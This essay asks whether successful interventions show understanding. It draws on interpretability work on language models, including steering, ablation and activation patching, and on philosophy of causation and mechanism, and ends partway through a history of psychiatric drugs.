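# Does successful intervention on a system show that we understand it?

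## Control, mechanism and understanding

Scientists often study a complex system by intervening on it, which means deliberately changing one part or state and seeing what else changes. Doctors intervene with drugs, neuroscientists with lesions, and, more recently, AI researchers by editing the internal states of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A successful intervention gives people control, the ability to produce a chosen change in the system's behaviour. Mechanistic understanding requires knowing the mechanism (the parts, what each one does, and how they fit together to produce the behaviour) well enough to explain the behaviour and predict it under new conditions and interventions. People often have control without this understanding, and it is not obvious how far controlling a system is evidence of understanding it.

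Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and people relieved headaches with it for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that, among other things, make nerve endings more sensitive to pain. His discovery explained a good part of what the drug does, but it did not explain headaches. Researchers still do not fully understand why an ordinary tension headache starts, and the fact that aspirin relieves one does not show what caused it.

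*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer case, from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers searched the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model, for "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. One of the millions they extracted responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held that feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public use the altered model for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. The company wrote that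 its ability to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand how large language models really work".

Perhaps it was. But the step from altering a feature to understanding a model is a long one, and it has several parts.

### Four claims

When someone reports a successful intervention, up to four claims may be in play, each stronger than the one before:

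1. The intervention changes the behaviour.
2. This part influences the behaviour.
3. The system ordinarily uses this part to produce the behaviour.
4. We know how the system produces the behaviour.

People who take aspirin for a headache feel better, but that alone does not show which part of the body is involved, since the relief might come from the glass of water, the expectation of relief or the passing of an hour. Placebo-controlled trials account for those possibilities, and biochemistry links the drug's effect to a particular enzyme, so researchers can say that the enzyme influences pain. This does not show that the enzyme was causing a particular headache before the tablet was taken, because a drug can dull pain by acting on something that was working normally. A full account of how the headache arose would require still more evidence.

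In the bridge demonstration, the change in behaviour is plain from the model's replies. To conclude that this particular feature influences talk of the bridge, we also need to know that an equally large push in a random direction would not do the same. That is easy to believe here because the result was so specific. It is much less clear whether Claude ordinarily relies on the feature when it writes about San Francisco, and the demonstration shows almost nothing about how the model gets from a question to a finished sentence.

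Researchers easily slip from one of these claims to another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of AI models and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", so the exact fraction should be treated with caution. Their worked example is clearer. If an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model starts refusing requests, the experimenter can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards.

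### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list of numbers that the model holds at a given layer and position while it processes an input is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update that each layer performs. Writing h for the activation, and leaving out some rescaling, it is

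new h = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h)).

The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from some token positions to others, which is how the word "Colosseum" near the start of a sentence can affect the word at the end. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately, and much of the model's factual recall seems to happen in these blocks. Every block adds its output to h and leaves the rest in place, so h, which researchers call the residual stream, acts as a shared channel that all later parts of the model can use. After the last layer, the model converts h into a score for each possible next token.

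*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five small models, each with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 individual neurons in the MLPs. An experimenter can read or overwrite the output of any of these parts and run the same input again with nothing else changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. This makes experiments on models unusually clean and easy to run, so a researcher who tries enough edits can expect some of them to change the output.

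### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation:

h → h + αv

Here v is a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets the strength of the intervention. A common way to get v is to collect activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract one set's average from the other's.

The bridge demonstration used a slightly different form of steering. Templeton and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network, to approximate each activation as a sum h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The largest version had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Replacing a feature's strength f with a chosen value c adds (c − f)d to the activation. On a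 prompt unrelated to the bridge, f is zero, so the replacement adds cd, with c set to ten times the feature's recorded maximum.

The 2026 reissue of *Scaling Monosemanticity* explains why the researchers thought using unrelated prompts strengthened their case. They had named the feature by looking at texts that activate it, and the name then correctly predicted what would happen when they amplified the feature in texts that do not. They called results like this "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched the model's own use of the features. A successful prediction about a new intervention is some evidence, but setting the feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in an off-distribution state, an internal state unlike any it reaches on ordinary inputs. An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, added that the median text in which the feature is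 active is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. From a rough reading of a graph, the critic estimated that the label fits fewer than a tenth of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues had already pointed out that the strongest activations affect behaviour most. This is a fair but partial answer, because it leaves open what the feature contributes when Claude writes an ordinary sentence about the bridge.

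Another experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary use. One feature was active on faulty code, such as a short program with a misspelled variable name. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that was not there. When they forced the activation far below zero on the faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault. This second result is evidence about what the feature does in its natural setting, because the feature was already active on that program, though the large negative value is again one that the model would not reach unaided.

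Ablation means removing a part's contribution. There is a difficulty here that lesions do not have in quite the same form: a model has no blank value for a part, so the experimenter has to write something in its place. If z(x) is the part's output on input x, the three usual choices are:

- zero ablation: z(x) → 0
- mean ablation: z(x) → z̄, the part's average output over many inputs
- resample ablation: z(x) → z(x′), its output on some other input x′

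Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different parts of an attention head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into its average and a remainder that depends on the input, z(x) = z̄ + δ(x). Zero ablation deletes both terms, while mean ablation deletes only δ(x). A head that writes nearly the same numbers for every input could therefore look important under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. Some early projects used zeros and others used averages. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the objection that both methods take the model too far from activations it could actually have, which is the argument for using activations from another input instead.

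How much the choice of replacement method matters depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test of a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that supposedly carries out a task. When the experimenters removed parts of the circuit, the results of the three methods were within seven percentage points of each other. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. The 33 percent figure overstates what the circuit can do, because some of the parts outside it work against the model's answer and zeroing them removes that opposition.

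Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation that the model has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and looks at how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this part by part gives a map of where the difference between the prompts matters. If M is the measure of performance, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", the effect of patching a part is

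effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the patched part).

The parts of the model that patching identifies depend on the choice of the other prompt. If the experimenter takes activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching identifies the parts that detect the language but misses those that retrieve the city. Resample ablation is the same operation, but the experimenter uses the borrowed activation to remove information.

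### Necessity and sufficiency

Interpretability researchers mostly use two causal notions, necessity and sufficiency, rather than philosophers' more elaborate theories of causation. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, researchers can replace everything outside the part and check whether the behaviour survives, or patch the part's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it. Steering shows sufficiency in a looser sense, because the rest of the model still runs as usual.

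These results are known to hold only under the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats ablation as evidence of necessity over a particular range of inputs, and steering as evidence of sufficiency in a particular context. It recommends checking both across many prompts and against controls.

Even within the tested range, a part that is sufficient to produce a behavior may perform very little of the computation behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. If the model is given random words but the neuron's activation is patched in from the original prompt, the model outputs "Prize" again. The neuron is sufficient because its activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Patching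 activations from the random words into the original prompt shows that the model also needs the head and both of the original words.

Showing that a part is necessary for a task can mislead, because the part may be necessary for nearly all tasks, like the power supply in a radio. As a partial check, Li and Subramani compared each ablation with a random control, the removal of an equally large random set of parts. For most of the circuits they found, the ablation did more damage than the control. They then compared circuits across six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding the circuits. The parts mattered, but little could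 be learned from the ablations about how the model does addition in particular.

### The larger of two numbers

Interventions are harder to interpret when a system has redundancy, meaning that other parts can do or take over a part's work. For example, a system with two parts, a and b, might output the larger of the two, max(a, b). On an input where a = b = 1, the output is 1. Removing a by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, because b is still 1. Setting a to 3 instead raises the output to 3.

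If removing a part leaves the output unchanged, that does not show the part is idle. An experimenter whose only test was removing a might conclude that a is idle, and the same reasoning would apply to b, but removing both takes the output to 0. The result also depends on the input. With a = 2 and b = 1, removing a lowers the output from 2 to 1.

The successful push is just as easy to misread. Imagine a different system whose output is simply b, unless a goes above 2, in which case the output is a. If a never exceeds 1 in ordinary use, it contributes nothing to ordinary behaviour and is only an emergency override. Starting from a = b = 1, the two systems respond like this:

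| Experiment | Output of max(a, b) | Output of the system with the override |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has only removed *a* and pushed it to 3 cannot tell which of the two systems they have. At its ordinary value, *a* can sustain the output by itself in only one of them. The push succeeds in both, so it does not show what *a* ordinarily does. An experiment on *b* would distinguish them. Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum was the same kind of push, so even its striking success left the feature's ordinary role uncertain.

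If the system instead outputs the smaller of the two numbers, the misleading results are reversed. Removing a now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while raising a to 3 does nothing because b keeps the output at 1. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates and note that the redundant case occurs in real language models, where "backup" attention heads take over a task when a researcher disrupts the heads that normally perform it.

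Evidence on how far control and understanding exist without each other in practice comes from philosophers' work on intervention, the history of psychiatric drugs, lesion studies of the brain, machines and small networks simple enough to check completely, and experiments that steer, ablate, patch and edit language models.

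## What philosophers of science say an intervention can show

A storm often follows when a barometer's needle falls, but pushing the needle down won't start a storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The philosopher James Woodward uses this example in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) to separate causes from mere signs. If X causes Y, then changing X in the right way would change Y. The basic idea predates Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, statisticians and designers of experiments have long found it useful, while philosophers tended to think it circular, or too closely tied to what humans happen to be able to do.

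### The right way to change something

Suppose a doctor hands out a pill that has no effect on the body, and the patients recover faster because they expect to. Handing out the pills changed the recovery, but the drug did not. Or suppose an experimenter sets the barometer's needle by hand but looks up the air pressure first and sets the needle to match. The needle and the storms will still go together, although one does not cause the other. Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention excludes both cases. If I is the intervention, X is the thing it changes and Y is the supposed effect, the conditions are roughly these:

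1. I alone fixes the value of X, overriding whatever normally sets it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

The pill violates the second condition, and the needle violates the third. The second is usually the hardest to meet, and whether an experiment meets it can depend on what X is supposed to be. Someone who overwrites an activation in a language model has complete control of those numbers, but the claim of interest is usually about something they are supposed to represent, such as politeness. Adding a large vector may change politeness along with several other things that also affect the reply, so the same edit can meet the condition if X is the activation but fail it if X is politeness.

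These conditions mention causes, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and Woodward does not try to. An experimenter need not know in advance whether X causes Y, but does need other causal knowledge to find out, including a fair amount about how the intervention works and what else influences Y.

They can still settle questions that observation cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two systems of equations of the following kind, in which U and V stand for outside influences. In the first system, X affects Z both directly and by way of Y:

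Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first line into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. If we keep the equation for Y and use this new one for Z, we have a second system in which Y has no effect on Z. The two systems fit exactly the same observations. Intervening on X does not separate them either, since raising X by 1 raises Z by 7 in both. Only an intervention on Y separates them, since raising Y by 1 raises Z by 3 in the first system and leaves it unchanged in the second. A researcher could therefore control Z perfectly through X and predict every result exactly without knowing whether most of X's effect on Z passes through Y.

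### What if things had been different?

Woodward's theory of explanation grows out of his view of causes. His example is the textbook account of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists imagine the wire as many short pieces. A piece with charge dq, at a distance s, contributes dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²) to the field, where ε₀ is a constant. Adding up the contributions along the whole wire gives

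E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length and r is the distance from the wire.

An older school of philosophers would have called this a good explanation because it derives the field from a law of nature. Woodward thinks it is good because it answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. The field would be twice as strong with twice the charge, and half as strong at twice the distance. The same method of adding up small contributions also gives the field if someone bends the wire into a ring, winds it into a coil or replaces it with a charged sphere. The explanation also shows that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

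Someone with the wire and a dial that sets its charge, but no theory, could double the charge and see the field double on a meter one metre away. They would have excellent control of the field at that spot and the answer to one what-if question. But their result fits both a field that weakens in proportion to the distance and one that weakens with the square of the distance, as it does around a sphere. They couldn't learn which is right by turning the dial, only by moving the meter.

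For this reason Woodward requires an explanation to rest on a relationship that is invariant, meaning it still holds when someone intervenes on the things it relates. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true through any change in the weather, but it becomes false if I add a penny, because being in my pocket does not make a coin a dime. An invariant relationship has to survive more than one sort of change, but it need not be a universal law, and most relationships in biology and economics are not.

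The size of an effect also depends on everything else that is going on. In Woodward's framework, the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background conditions B, is

effect = Y(X set to x, in B) − Y(X set to x′, in B).

Without B, the expression would have no definite value. For instance, in a system that outputs the larger of two numbers, the effect of removing one number depends on the value of the other.

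### Using a thing and knowing what it is

Ian Hacking instead argued, in the chapter "Experimentation and scientific realism" of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), that experiments give us our best reason to believe in things too small to observe. His reason was that physicists manipulate these things as tools for studying something else, not that experiments confirm theories about them. In his best-known example, physicists searching for quarks adjusted the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. The electrons were no longer the object of study, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

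This argument concerns whether entities exist, which Hacking distinguished from whether theories about them are true. He pointed out that members of the same laboratory team may hold incompatible accounts of the electron and still all use the electron gun successfully. If he is right, using a thing successfully is good evidence that it exists but weak evidence that we have described it correctly.

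The history of chemistry suggests that even this needs care. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated a lead ore in "inflammable air" and saw the air disappear as shiny lead formed. He believed that inflammable air was phlogiston, a substance that metals lose when they burn, and that he had just put it back. We would say that hydrogen had removed oxygen from lead oxide. The experiment works every time, even though phlogiston does not exist. A defender of Hacking can reply that Priestley was manipulating something real, namely hydrogen, but had the wrong description of it. That seems right to me, but it supports only the rather modest conclusion that something there has this effect.

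The same caution applies to a language model. If adding a vector labelled "honesty" changes what the model writes, the vector has an effect, but the label could still be wrong. Ruyant goes further in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, arguing that Hacking's position works only if we accept a weaker, more practical meaning of "real".

### How it could work and how it does

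*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard modern account of mechanisms, and stresses that the parts and their activities must actively produce the result. One of its examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A change in voltage spreads along the cell's membrane and repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Another section bends into the pore, and its pattern of charges lets sodium through selectively. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage inside the cell.

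In a mechanism, each step produces the next. If biologists knew only that a neuron's voltage changes and that sodium then enters, they would have what Machamer and colleagues call a sketch, an account with some of the steps missing. Many successful interventions leave us with such a sketch.

An account that looks complete can also be false. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with each amino acid fitting into a hole of the right shape in the double helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, because biochemists had found that proteins form in association with RNA. This was a good hypothesis because it described parts and an activity that would put the amino acids in order, and it agreed with the evidence of the time. But biologists found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, has very similar sequences in species whose DNA is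 very different, so its holes were unlikely to differ enough to build such different proteins. The real mechanism depends on messenger RNA, which carries a copy of the DNA sequence, and on transfer RNAs, which bring the amino acids and pair with the copy by hydrogen bonds.

Machamer and colleagues conclude that an account may show how something possibly works, how it plausibly works or how it actually works, and that all three can make it intelligible. The sense that everything fits together is therefore little evidence of which kind of account we have. The evidence against the holes came from comparing species, without any intervention.

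### Does this part belong to the mechanism?

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. Roughly, it does if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Philosophers call this mutual manipulability. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when tapped on the head. To find out whether a certain touch neuron belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still retreats, stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm retreats without a tap, and tap the worm while recording from the neuron to see whether the neuron's activity changes.

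Requiring effects in both directions rules out some factors that are not part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person works on a mental task, but Craver argued that preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task, so the rise is not part of how they do it. Conversely, stopping someone's heart will stop them from doing long division, but giving them a harder problem has very little effect on their heart.

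The second half of Craver's test requires us to intervene on a whole to see what happens to its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that no such intervention can satisfy Woodward's conditions. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and their tissue collapses. The folding consists of these events, so it cannot change unless some of them change. But it does not cause them, because a whole does not cause its own parts. A touch that changes the folding must therefore reach the cells by some route other than the folding, which Woodward's second condition forbids. Such an intervention is called "fat-handed" because it changes several things at once. If Craver's test requires ideal interventions, nothing can pass it, and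 by that test no mechanism has any parts.

Woodward later relaxed his conditions for cases like this, but Baumgartner and Gebharter found that a problem with the evidence remained. The experimenter would see the same correlations if the touch affected the folding and the cells separately, with no other connection between the two. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest continuing to look for something that changes the folding but not the cells. If every cause found also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the folding is made up of what the cells do. This inference is reasonable, but a new experiment could always overturn it.

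Craver accepted part of the criticism. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), stop treating the behaviour as a whole that one can push on. They treat it as a process with an input, such as the tap, and an output, such as the retreat, and ask whether the part lies causally between them. Four results together are enough to show that it does:

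- When the experimenter supplies the input but blocks the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
- When the experimenter stimulates the part, the output occurs.
- When the input produces the output in the usual way, the part is active.
- The activity in the first two experiments matches the activity in the third, in kind and in approximate size.

The last condition, matching, is new and important to the question of control. Brushing a worm's head makes the touch neuron fire faster, and driving the neuron extremely hard can kill it. Both effects are real, but we cannot combine them to conclude that brushing a worm's head kills the neuron, because the brush never drives it that hard. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for how close a match must be. But Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration clearly fails the condition, by design, because it pushed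 the feature far above its ordinary range.

A part can also fail these tests and still belong to the mechanism. Removing one kidney may not disturb the concentration of a person's blood, because the other kidney compensates, but both were regulating it before. A bicycle needs the bracket that holds its pedal spindle, but nobody can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket. Craver and colleagues therefore offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

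Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think this gives up too much. A test that is only sufficient can never rule a part out, so it cannot show when an explanation includes something irrelevant. They also object that tapping the worm changes the input to the behaviour, whereas changing the behaviour itself would mean something like rewiring the worm's brain. On their reading, all that remains is the ordinary search for causes between an input and an output. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the new version makes the relation between part and mechanism causal, but is less troubled. Şerban works through classic experiments on nerve impulses and concludes that explanations by mechanism get their power from careful study of complicated causal structures and do not need a special relation of their own.

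Whoever is right about the metaphysics, researchers still need several different experiments, with interventions of realistic strength, to show that a part belongs to a mechanism. Even then, the result concerns only that part. A biologist could run all of these experiments on every neuron between the tap and the retreat and still not know what each one contributes or how they work together.

### Is control a kind of understanding?

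Some philosophers would say that the argument so far separates understanding too sharply from practice. Hasok Chang, in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), treats knowledge primarily as an ability to do things, and judges it by how well our actions fit together in achieving our aims. On this view, someone who can reliably change a system's behaviour already knows something about it, and Priestley knew a great deal about making lead.

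In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen reached a related position by arguing that an explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and that what counts as a good answer depends on what the questioner wants to know. He tells of a tower built to a particular height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but here the desired shadow explains the height. His account offers pragmatists the idea that there is no single, complete answer to "why" independent of our particular purposes, though he did not claim that control is enough for understanding.

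Scientific practice gives this view some support. Machamer and colleagues observe that scientists in every field stop explaining at some level. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds rather than going on to quantum mechanics. If an explanation may rest on parts that scientists can work with but do not explain, the pragmatist can fairly ask why a reliable intervention should count for less.

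Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. For example, if we heat a gas in a sealed container, its molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Someone who has learned only that turning up the flame raises the gauge reading can control the pressure just as well, but they have no way to work out what would happen if one wall could slide outwards, while someone with the molecular theory does.

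Stephen Grimm similarly holds that understanding why something happened involves grasping how it depended on something else, which is more than accepting on good authority that it did. A driver whose mechanic says the alternator has failed knows, in a sense, why the car won't start, but may have no idea what would be different if the alternator were working and the battery were dead.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Regt also regards understanding as a skill, the skill of reasoning with a theory, and Grimm's grasp of dependence is largely an ability to answer Woodward's what-if questions. A pragmatist can reasonably count control as understanding if it includes working out what will happen under untried conditions. But control that only means getting one desired result in familiar circumstances leaves out most of what de Regt and Grimm care about. The successes that people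 cite as evidence of understanding are very often of this narrower kind.

### Understanding without control

We can also understand a system without being able to intervene on it. Nobody can move the Moon, but physicists understand very well how it raises the tides. The tide-raising force falls with the cube of the Moon's distance, so doubling the distance would reduce the force to an eighth. The Moon's orbit provides a small natural experiment every month. The Moon is about 12 percent farther away at its farthest than at its nearest, and the tide-raising force is nearly 40 percent stronger when it is near.

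Causes that people can't manipulate are a problem for anyone who ties causation to human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price held that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They had to explain how friction between continental plates could have caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, since no agent can move a continental plate. They answered that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble the plates in the relevant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size, so we must already know about the causes to judge the resemblance. Woodward avoids this problem because his interventions don't require a human being. A natural process can count as an intervention, and some of the interventions in his what-if questions may be physically impossible.

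Hacking, however, accepted this awkward consequence. In a 1989 essay on gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend the light of whatever lies behind them, he declined to be a realist about things in distant space that we can observe but cannot use. This seems a lot to give up for the argument that electrons are real because we can spray them, and it shows that our ability to use something works much better as a way to establish that it exists than as a requirement for believing that it does.

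The Sun is perhaps the best example. Astrophysicists worked out that it shines by nuclear fusion without ever controlling it, though they relied partly on laboratory measurements of nuclear reactions, which did involve control. Their models predicted how many neutrinos, tiny particles that hardly interact with anything, should reach the Earth. From the late 1960s Raymond Davis looked for them with a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota mine, and found only about a third as many as expected. For three decades physicists did not know whether the experiment, the account of the Sun or the physics of neutrinos was wrong. In 2001 and 2002 a detector in Sudbury, Canada, showed that the missing neutrinos had changed on the way into other types, which Davis's tank could not detect. The total was close to the prediction, so the account of the Sun's core had been right.

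## Psychiatric drugs that worked before their action was known

Unlike astrophysicists, who came to understand the Sun without being able to change it, psychiatrists of the 1950s could relieve mania, psychosis and depression with drugs but did not know how the drugs worked. Doctors found the first of these drugs between 1949 and 1957, while following mistaken theories or looking for something else.

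### Lithium

John Cade, a psychiatrist at a small hospital near Melbourne, thought that mania might come from an excess of some normal substance in the body, much as the symptoms of an overactive thyroid come from too much hormone. If so, the excess should turn up in the urine. Fountoulakis recounts in *The Rise of a Legend* (2025) that Cade injected urine into guinea pigs and concluded that urine from manic patients could kill them at a third of the dose needed with other people's urine. Fountoulakis thinks Cade was mistaken about this.

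Urea, a waste product, killed the animals in the same way, but manic patients had no more of it than other people, so Cade looked for something that made it more poisonous. He suspected uric acid, but it hardly dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. Schioldann's *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry* quotes Cade's account of the results. The salt made urea less deadly. A dose of urea that killed five guinea pigs out of ten killed none of another ten when he added lithium carbonate. Lithium carbonate by itself left the animals awake but "extremely lethargic" for an hour or two.

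Cade took lithium himself to check that it was safe, then gave it to 19 patients in 1948. All ten with mania improved within a couple of weeks, and those who stopped taking it relapsed. Three of the six with schizophrenia became calmer but were otherwise no better, and the three with melancholia did not change. Cade had no control group, but his first patient had been manic in hospital for five years, so a spontaneous recovery within weeks of starting lithium was unlikely.

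Very little of the reasoning behind the trial has held up. The Danish researcher Mogens Schou could produce the lethargy only with strongly toxic doses, and concluded that Cade had poisoned his guinea pigs rather than calmed them. Cade was so impressed by lithium's effect on mania that he wondered whether a lack of lithium caused the illness. Doctors call this kind of inference, from what relieves a condition to what caused it, *ex juvantibus*. But healthy people have hardly any lithium in their blood, so manic patients were not short of it.

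### Chlorpromazine

Chlorpromazine came out of a failed search for a malaria drug, as Lyman and McCutcheon (2025) describe in *Antipsychotic drugs at 75*. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc made a family of compounds, some of which worked against allergies and made people drowsy. A navy surgeon, Henri Laborit, wanted something to protect his patients from the shock of surgery. When he gave them chlorpromazine, they stayed conscious but lost interest in what was going on around them, and he suggested that psychiatrists might find a use for the drug.

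In 1952 Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker reported giving chlorpromazine to 38 agitated patients in Paris. One of the first, a labourer who had been attacking strangers, recovered in three weeks. According to Moncrieff (2013), in *Magic Bullets for Mental Disorders*, they believed that the drug put people into an unusual but useful state of emotional indifference with a clear mind. They did not think it corrected the cause of the labourer's illness. Deniker later argued that the benefit came from a syndrome resembling Parkinson's disease, and that doctors should try to produce it.

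By 1954, some American psychiatrists were saying that the drug treated schizophrenia itself. Psychiatrists who disagreed prescribed the same drug for the same patients, much as Hacking's physicists could share an electron gun while disagreeing about electrons.

### Iproniazid and imipramine

Patients who took iproniazid for tuberculosis in the early 1950s gained energy, ate and slept better, and became more sociable, according to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*. The Associated Press reported that patients at Sea View Hospital in New York were "dancing in the halls" despite having holes in their lungs. *The Tuberculosis-Depression Syndemic and Evolution of Pharmaceutical Therapeutics* credits these effects to isoniazid, a closely related drug, though most histories name iproniazid. In 1957 the psychiatrist Nathan Kline tried iproniazid on psychiatric patients, and 70 percent of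 those hospitalized for depression improved markedly. He called it a "psychic energizer" and believed that such drugs restored a normal mood rather than causing euphoria, as stimulants do.

The Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn was looking for a drug similar to chlorpromazine when he tested imipramine for the drug company Geigy. *The Clinical Discovery of Imipramine* reports that imipramine did not reliably help psychosis, but some patients with schizophrenia became mildly manic, and the few who were also depressed seemed to cheer up. Kuhn then gave it to about 100 depressed patients and published the results in 1957. He already thought a drug for depression was possible, since opium and electroconvulsive therapy relieved depression and both evidently acted on the brain. Kuhn (1958) concluded that imipramine worked mainly in "endogenous" depression, which seems to arise from within rather than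 from events. *Everyday transgressions of borderlines* reports that Geigy's staff later remembered the discovery as luck, while Kuhn remembered it as the result of careful observation, though both may be right.

Pharmacologists soon built theories of depression and schizophrenia on what these drugs do to the brain's chemical messengers.

### How well the drugs work

In an early controlled trial of chlorpromazine, published in 1954, 27 patients took the drug and a placebo in alternating periods. Seven clearly improved, eleven improved slightly and nine did not improve. Many still had delusions but were less troubled by them. In a trial of nearly 700 men in American veterans' hospitals, published in 1960, chlorpromazine did better than both a placebo and phenobarbital, an ordinary sedative.

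In 1964 the US National Institute of Mental Health reported a trial of chlorpromazine and two newer drugs against placebo in several hundred newly admitted patients. The drugs reduced hallucinations, incoherent speech, apathy and withdrawal as well as agitation. The investigators concluded that the drugs were "anti-schizophrenic" and doubted whether they should still be called tranquillisers. Moncrieff objects that the trial did not compare the drugs with another sedative and was not designed to show how they worked. The veterans' trial partly answers her, because it shows that ordinary sedation is not enough. But it doesn't rule out Delay and Deniker's view that the drugs helped by producing a special kind of indifference.

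Antidepressants have a smaller effect. In the early placebo-controlled trials of imipramine, by Ban's account, 65 percent of patients improved on the drug and 31 percent on placebo. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 522 double-blind trials, most lasting about eight weeks, with 116,477 patients in total. It was a network meta-analysis, which uses comparisons between drugs as well as comparisons with placebo. Patients counted as responding if their depression score fell by at least half. All 21 drugs did better than placebo, and the odds of responding were between 1.37 and 2.13 times as high as on placebo. If 35 patients in 100 respond to placebo, about 42 would respond to the weakest drug and 53 to the strongest.

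They also calculated a standardised difference:

(average score on placebo − average score on the drug) / standard deviation = 0.30

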